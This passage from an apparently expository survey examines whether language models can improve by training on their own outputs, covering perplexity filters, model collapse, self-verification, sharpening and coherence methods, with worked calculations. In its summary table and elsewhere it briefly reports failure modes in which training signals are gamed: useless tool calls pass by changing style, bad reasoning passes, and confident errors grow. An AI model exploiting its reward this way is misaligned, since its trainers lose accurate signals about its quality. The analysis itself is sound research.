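Likelihood is also a poor guide to which outputs are correct. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a Transformer to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices, which a program can check. For 60.4% of the matrices, at least one of the model's 50 candidate answers was within 1% of the true answer. The candidate with the lowest perplexity was that close for only 19.2% of them, slightly fewer than when the model took the most likely token at each step (20.2%).

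A new model trained on 10 million unfiltered answers, fifty times the original training set, was worse than the model that had written them. Training only on answers within 1% of the truth nearly doubled accuracy. A filter that kept every correct answer could apparently let through about half of the wrong ones before the new model did no better than the old one.

Their theory explains why a mediocre check can be enough. Suppose the generator labels a share $p$ of examples wrongly, and the check keeps a share $\phi$ of the correct labels and $\psi$ of the wrong ones. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones among the survivors when

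$$(1-p)\,\phi > p\,\psi, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p < \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}$$

Feng and colleagues prove that, with two classes and unlimited data, the next model is always right if the generator's error rate is below a threshold and always wrong if it is above. If a check keeps 90% of correct labels and 60% of wrong ones, the threshold is 0.6, so the next model can be right even when the generator is wrong more often than right. With no check, the threshold is 0.5.

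Feng and colleagues' second experiment complicates the case against perplexity. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a collection of news articles with human summaries, then had it summarise all of the articles. Training on the summaries to which it gave the lowest perplexity produced a better model than the one that wrote them. Selecting summaries with Llama-3, a stronger summariser, worked no better than choosing at random. Feng and colleagues suggest that self-selection favoured examples that were easy to learn, and they point out that the extra articles supplied new information. The experiment also ran for only one round and scored summaries by word overlap with human ones, so it wouldn't show a gradual loss of variety.

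### When the check is too weak or too narrow

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, ran the loop for five rounds with models that write programs. In each round the model generated code, a filter selected 5,000 samples, and the model trained on them. The figures are percentages of problems solved on two programming benchmarks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+:

| | Qwen2.5-Coder, HumanEval+ | Qwen2.5-Coder, MBPP+ | StarCoder2, HumanEval+ | StarCoder2, MBPP+ |
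|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 37.2 | 58.2 | 27.4 | 49.2 |
| No filter | 4.3 | 8.2 | 10.4 | 17.2 |
| Code compiles | 9.8 | 12.7 | 8.5 | 7.4 |
| Not too short or repetitive | 8.5 | 9.8 | 9.1 | 9.8 |
| Lowest perplexity | 8.5 | 10.1 | 8.5 | 11.4 |
| Model's own rating | 12.2 | 7.1 | 12.2 | 6.6 |

Every version ended far below its starting point, and no filter was consistently best. These results don't establish Song and colleagues' conclusion that stable retraining needs external verification, though it may be true, because on StarCoder2 the compile check did worse than no filter. None of the filters, including the compile check, tested whether the code solved its task. Adding 5% of fresh, verified data didn't help.

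Some of the damage may come from training for 3,000 steps on only 5,000 samples in each round, rather than from using model-generated code. The main comparisons don't include the same training on human-written programs.

Song and colleagues' theory is sound, though. If a model comes to give all of its own output the same score, filtering by that score has no effect.

Even a check based on real data can do harm if that data is narrow. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) consider a hospital or bank that selects synthetic data by its similarity to its own records. They prove, for data with a bell-shaped distribution, that selecting towards a single target shrinks the variety to zero even when each new batch is added to the earlier data. Each batch would otherwise vary about as much as the pool it joins, but selection makes it narrower,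 and the original data become an ever smaller share of the pool.

They tested this on images, with skewed sets of real pictures as the references. After ten rounds on CIFAR-10, recall, which measures how much of the real variety the generated images cover, was 0.48 with random selection. It was 0.35 when they chose the images closest to the centre of the reference set, and 0.58 when they combined the references of ten separate holders. A perplexity filter also selects towards a narrow target, the text the model already finds likely, so the proof gives some reason to expect that accumulation alone wouldn't prevent a loss of variety.

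### Which conditions resemble real training

Complete replacement is the least realistic condition. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that successive versions of Meta's Llama models trained on 1.4 trillion, 2 trillion and 15 trillion tokens, which presumably included both old human text and new machine text. The web also contains the output of many different models, a situation that *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) studies directly. People choose and edit much of what they publish, which is an uneven kind of outside check.

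Accumulation is therefore the better model of web data, but the mix of human and generated text is hard to control when generated pages carry no label. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) proposes using a detector for machine-written text to control it. *SynthSentry* (2026) observes that the studies of collapse describe how it unfolds but offer no way to tell whether an unlabelled collection is contaminated with generated text.

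Developers who generate training data on purpose have more control, since they know which text is synthetic and can often check it, as STaR does with reference answers. Repeated rounds of training can still reduce performance. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, *Spend Wisely* (2025) filtered each round's output with a reward model. When every round used the same amount of data, performance first improved and then declined. Increasing the amount each round gave steadier gains, in line with Xu and colleagues' result, although performance in some of those runs also declined after very long fine-tuning.

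## What separates the cases that work from those that fail

In all seven cases the model's own probabilities produce the loss. The cases differ in how much of the scored text the model gets to choose, and in whether anything from outside can contradict it:

| Case | Text scored | Who wrote it | What the model may change | Where outside information enters | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
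| Tool calls | The next few words of a web page | People | The call placed before them | The page and the tool's result | Useless calls pass by changing the style |
| Choosing training text | Tokens on web pages | Mostly people | Nothing in the text | The page and the reference model's data | Noise looks like difficulty |
| Reasoning with a known answer | The reference answer | The dataset's makers | The thought before it | The answer | Bad reasoning passes, or thoughts vanish |
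| Reasoning on ordinary text | The next word or words | People | The thought before them | The text | Thoughts copy common mistakes |
| Label discovery | Labels on given claims | The model | Every label | The claims and the consistency rules | Another feature displaces truth |
| Confidence rewards | The model's answer | The model | The whole answer | The questions | Confident errors grow |
| Repeated retraining | The last model's output | The last model | The next model's training text | Any real text or checks in the mix | Rare material disappears |

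A short calculation shows how much it matters whether the model writes the scored words itself.

### One update with two rewards

Suppose a model writes one of three thoughts, A, B or C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. When training balances a reward $r$ against a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the optimum multiplies each probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. If the reward is the thought's own log-probability, this gives

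$$q(z) \propto p(z)\,e^{\log p(z)/\beta} = p(z)^{1+1/\beta}$$

a formula that appears in Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. With $\beta = 1$ it squares every probability.

Now let the reward be the log-probability of the next words $x$ on a web page, given the thought. With $\beta = 1$ the optimum is

$$q(z) \propto p(z)\,p(x \mid z)$$

This is Bayes' rule. The model's original probabilities are the prior, and the web page is the evidence.

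| Thought | Before training | Probability of the page's next words after it | Rewarded for its own probability | Rewarded for predicting the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

Squaring can't change the order, because the larger of two probabilities always has the larger square. Two more rounds of squaring would raise A's probability to 0.98, whether or not A is good. The web page moves B from second place to first, because the model's initial preference for A doesn't make the page's words more likely after A.

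The match with Bayes' rule is exact only at $\beta = 1$. Using a smaller $\beta$ or training on the same page repeatedly counts that page more than once. A second round on this page would give B a probability of 0.82, which is more confidence than one page justifies. The result also depends on the figures 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, which come from the model. The page determines the words to be predicted, but a model that misinterprets a thought will miscalculate how well that thought predicts them.

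### How sharpening can raise accuracy

Squaring preserves the order of whole outputs, but a model writes one token at a time, which leaves some room for improvement. Suppose it starts a solution with "So" with probability 0.6 and "Let" with probability 0.4. "So" has four possible continuations, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. "Let" has two, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Greedy decoding picks "So", the more likely first word, and produces a solution with an overall probability of 0.18. The most likely solution starts with "Let" and has a probability of 0.36.

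After the probabilities are squared and rescaled, that solution has a probability of 0.58, and "Let" is the more likely first word. Greedy decoding now finds the solution. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds the most likely output when its probability is above one half. If the solution is correct, the model has become more accurate without any outside information.

They describe the improvement as computational. A model can easily calculate the probability of a finished output, but finding the likeliest output can be extremely hard, so training can usefully store the result of a search. How long the search takes depends on *coverage*, the probability the model already gives to its likeliest output $y^*$:

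$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{p(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

If this probability is 0.5 on half the questions and 0.01 on the rest, $C$ is 51, and nearly all of that comes from the harder half. Huang and colleagues prove that, for some families of models, any method that only samples outputs and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to $C$. Sampling many outputs, keeping the most likely one and fine-tuning on it comes close to this limit, if the network can represent the result.

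The condition is hard to meet for long outputs. A 200-token solution with an average loss of only 0.1 per token has a probability of about two in a billion. Huang and colleagues therefore analyse a weaker goal as well, in which an output only has to be nearly as likely as the best one. They also show that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid the dependence on coverage, but only when the probabilities are structured so that seeing some outputs helps to find better ones. Their clearest example is a simple linear model.

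None of these theorems proves that the most likely output is correct. Huang and colleagues tested that assumption on seven models and six kinds of task. Choosing the most likely of 50 outputs beat a single random draw for every combination of model and task, but beat greedy decoding for only some. Fine-tuning on the chosen outputs raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, by 19% over greedy decoding on MATH and by 2% on GSM8K. Both figures come from the best point in each training run, so they may somewhat overstate the gains.

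Drawing more outputs sometimes lowered accuracy, either because the model was weak or because the most likely outputs were short ones that skipped the reasoning. The 50 outputs nearly always included a correct one, but the probability was often a poor way to pick it out.

### Recognising a right answer

A model might have a better way to check its outputs, such as reading each one and giving a verdict. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much this could help using the *generation–verification gap*, the accuracy of the outputs that pass the model's own check minus the accuracy of all its outputs.

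Suppose 40% of the outputs are right, and the model accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Then 32% of all outputs are right and accepted, and 24% are wrong and accepted. Accuracy is 57% among the accepted outputs and 40% among all outputs, so the gap is 17 points. If the model accepted 80% of both kinds, the gap would be zero.

Retraining on the accepted outputs improves accuracy by at least the gap, minus whatever accuracy the new model loses in imitating them. This follows almost directly from the definitions. An improvement requires outputs that vary in quality, a check that tells good ones from bad, and an update that teaches the model to imitate the accepted ones faithfully. Whether a given model can supply the check has to be tested by experiment.

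Song and colleagues found that the smallest models gained nothing useful from checking their own answers. On 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles, a Qwen2 model with 72 billion parameters was right 8.8% of the time, and self-checking added 17 points, but the 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing. In principle, checking a sudoku is far easier than solving one, but the smaller model couldn't do it reliably. On trivia questions, self-checking added less than one point for every Qwen2 model, including one that answered 41% correctly.

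The gains also ran out quickly. On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The chance that at least one of many attempts was right fell too, so the models were losing rare correct answers. Some of the first-round improvement came from the two smaller models learning the required answer format, not from checking.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, and tested them throughout training. The models consistently learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it, and later training on unrelated facts damaged recall more than recognition. This complicates the trivia result, which suggests that checking a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. The gap between recognition and recall opened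 and closed without showing in the training loss, which fell smoothly.

These findings are compatible with the near-zero gap on trivia. Davidson and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to recognise, whereas Song and colleagues' filter could choose only among answers the model had written. If a model never writes the name of the cure, being able to recognise it doesn't help in rejection sampling. That ability could help if the prompt included candidate answers from elsewhere.

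Recognition can also lag behind generation. When Davidson and colleagues changed a fact in the training text, the models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one. A model in this state could let outdated answers through when filtering its own training data.

### Coherence as a prior

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* offers a theory for methods that score a whole set of answers together. It measures coherence as the total log-probability of the set, with each answer predicted from the ones before it, whereas ICM predicts each answer from all the others.

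Scoring answers together can change which answer to one question is most likely, which squaring that question's probabilities alone can't do. In the paper's example, there is a 30% chance that someone uses mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% is split equally among four combinations: mustard or some other sauce on burgers, with ketchup or some other sauce on fries. For burgers alone, mustard is more likely than mayonnaise, at 35% to 30%. But mayonnaise on both is the most likely pair, at 30% against 17.5% for each of the others. Squaring the probabilities of the pairs and rescaling them to sum to 100% gives mayonnaise a 42% chance on burgers and mustard 29%.

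The main guarantee concerns a set of answers with coherence $\chi$, measured in bits and never above zero. If $N$ randomly chosen questions have true labels, then with probability $1-\delta$

$$\big|\text{accuracy on all questions} - \text{accuracy on the labelled ones}\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{-2\chi + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

With 1,000 labels and $\delta = 0.05$, the two accuracies differ by at most 11 points if the coherence is −10 bits and 32 points if it is −100. So a coherent set of answers that fits the known labels is more likely to be right elsewhere. The bound is infinite when there are no labels, which is the situation label discovery is meant for.

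A further theorem shows that measuring coherence with the model closest to the process that generates the true answers maximises a lower bound on accuracy in very unlucky cases. A pretrained model is the natural candidate. But the paper points out that a method that maximises a lower bound need not be the most accurate in practice. Its experiments also don't compare coherence with other ways of restraining a model.

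The paper argues that success without new labels is possible because a pretrained model has already absorbed many true ones. Searching for answers that are coherent under such a model would then be roughly equivalent to fitting those labels too. This is plausible, but it remains a conjecture supported by a heuristic argument.

In the main experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model repeatedly re-answered 100 GSM8K problems, using its answers to some as examples for the others. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. The best round in each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires the true answers. Half of the new answers had to come from the original prompt, because without this the process sometimes settled on a narrow set of poor answers.

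False systems of belief, such as conspiracy theories, can also be coherent. The paper argues that most of them contradict the pretraining data and so score badly. That helps against claims that most writing contradicts, but much less against errors that people often repeat, or when another feature is more salient than truth, as political leaning was in the tests of label discovery. The paper leaves open whether the pretrained model's knowledge is enough to single out one correct set of labels.

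### Can a closed loop add accuracy?

Several papers argue that a model can't learn anything new from itself. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) bases this on the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal can't increase its information about something else. Let $X$ be the facts to learn and $P_t$ the model after $t$ rounds. If each round uses nothing about $X$ except what is already in $P_t$, then

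$$I(P_{t+1}; X) \le I(P_t; X)$$

where $I$ measures shared information. Outside data or a check against the truth breaks the assumption. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) derives the same limit and adds that limited samples and imperfect training usually make the inequality strict, so performance falls over the rounds.

The inequality is correct, but the last step doesn't follow from it because information isn't the same as accuracy. A model that answers every yes-or-no question wrongly has as much information about the answers as one that is always right, since reversing its answers would take its accuracy from 0% to 100%. Nothing inside the model indicates that they need reversing, but a single true label would.

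Huang and colleagues accept the inequality, which is why they call sharpening computational. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) similarly allows that, when computation is limited, a different search can make other parts of the same information usable.

Researchers therefore disagree mainly about how much more accuracy can be drawn out of what a model already knows, and whether training on its own signals can do so. The coherence paper is optimistic and suggests running the process at close to the scale of pretraining. Other results give less reason for optimism. In experiments by Song and colleagues, gains ended within three rounds, and He and colleagues observed collapses when models were rewarded for confidence.

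*On-Policy Self-Training* (October 2026) falls in between. Its model writes its own problems and answers from short descriptions of topics. It then learns from a copy of itself that can see the generated answer, rather than training on that answer directly. This beat ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same generated data, as well as methods that use carefully chosen questions. But the check measures agreement, so consistent errors still enter the training data, and the experiments used only small models.

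### Text that repeats mistakes

Outside text can correct a model's preferences, but the correction depends on what people wrote. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The test compared the probability of the correct solution with that of every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution a 50% share.

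An 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59% of the time when the errors were random, but 49% of the time, no better than copying, when all the errors followed one consistent false rule. The contrast held in models with up to 3 billion parameters. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. When 80% did, it preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs.

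In one exception, the correct solution kept a small advantage over a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a problem. Krestnikov doesn't have an explanation for this. The models were small and the errors artificial, but it makes sense that training on text would give some protection against scattered mistakes and little or none against a mistake that everyone makes in the same way.

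A model can even surpass its sources when their mistakes are scattered. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on records of chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in the data. They prove that sampling at a low temperature can make this possible. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) identifies uncorrelated errors across sources as the condition for this kind of improvement.

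For example, suppose players find the right move 40% of the time and otherwise choose equally among six bad ones. A model that imitates them also finds the right move 40% of the time. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, as the confidence reward did above, and the right move rises to 73%. If the players instead all made the same wrong move the other 60% of the time, squaring would cut the right move to 31%. Sharpening therefore works well when outside text has already made the right answer the most likely one.

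### Predictable text and useful text

Even when the text is accurate, predicting it better isn't the same as becoming more useful. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study models that get $N$ attempts at a problem and submit the best one. What matters then is whether good responses are within reach. They measure the share of responses that the model makes at least $N$ times too rare:

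$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr\!\left[\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

A model that makes every response in the data ten times too rare, and wastes the remaining probability on nonsense, has a loss log 10, or about 2.3, above the minimum. A second model that gives 95% of the responses exactly the right probability, but makes the other 5% about 485 million times too rare, has a loss only 1.0 above the minimum, because 0.05 × log(485 million) is about 1. With 100 attempts, the first model makes no response too rare to reach, but the second will practically never produce any of that 5%. If those responses are needed, the second model is worse despite its lower loss.

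In experiments on a graph puzzle, Chen and colleagues found that the fit to the data could keep improving while coverage got worse. According to their theory, though, ordinary next-token pretraining as a whole improves coverage, often faster than it improves the loss, if the network can represent the data and the data contain good responses. So a low loss on suitable text is a good sign, though comparing losses is a poor way to choose between two particular models.

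The loss is also summed over every token, so many small improvements unrelated to reasoning can outweigh a few large ones that depend on it. Suppose three tokens in a 100-token passage require reasoning, and a good thought lowers the loss on each by 1.0, for a total of 3.0. A thought that only identifies the passage as a formal report might lower the loss on the other 97 by 0.05 each, for a total of 4.85, and so get a larger reward. Scoring only the difficult tokens would reverse this result, but those tokens include names and numbers that no thought could predict.

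Ordinary text can teach reasoning even if the signal is weak and noisy, provided there is enough of it. Suppose a sound habit of reasoning lowers the loss by just 0.01 per scored position, while chance variation has a standard deviation of 1. After 100 positions, the expected gain is 1 and the standard deviation of the total is 10, so chance variation hides the benefit. After a million positions, the expected gain is 10,000, which is ten times the standard deviation of 1,000. Krestnikov found a similar effect when each correct solution was set against four random errors. The models gave the correct solution 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% that copying would give.

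But a larger corpus doesn't remove a bias. If a habit of imitating style lowers the loss by 0.02 per position, it lowers the total loss over a million positions by 20,000, and training will favour it just as reliably. Much therefore depends on choosing text in which the next words follow from sound reasoning.
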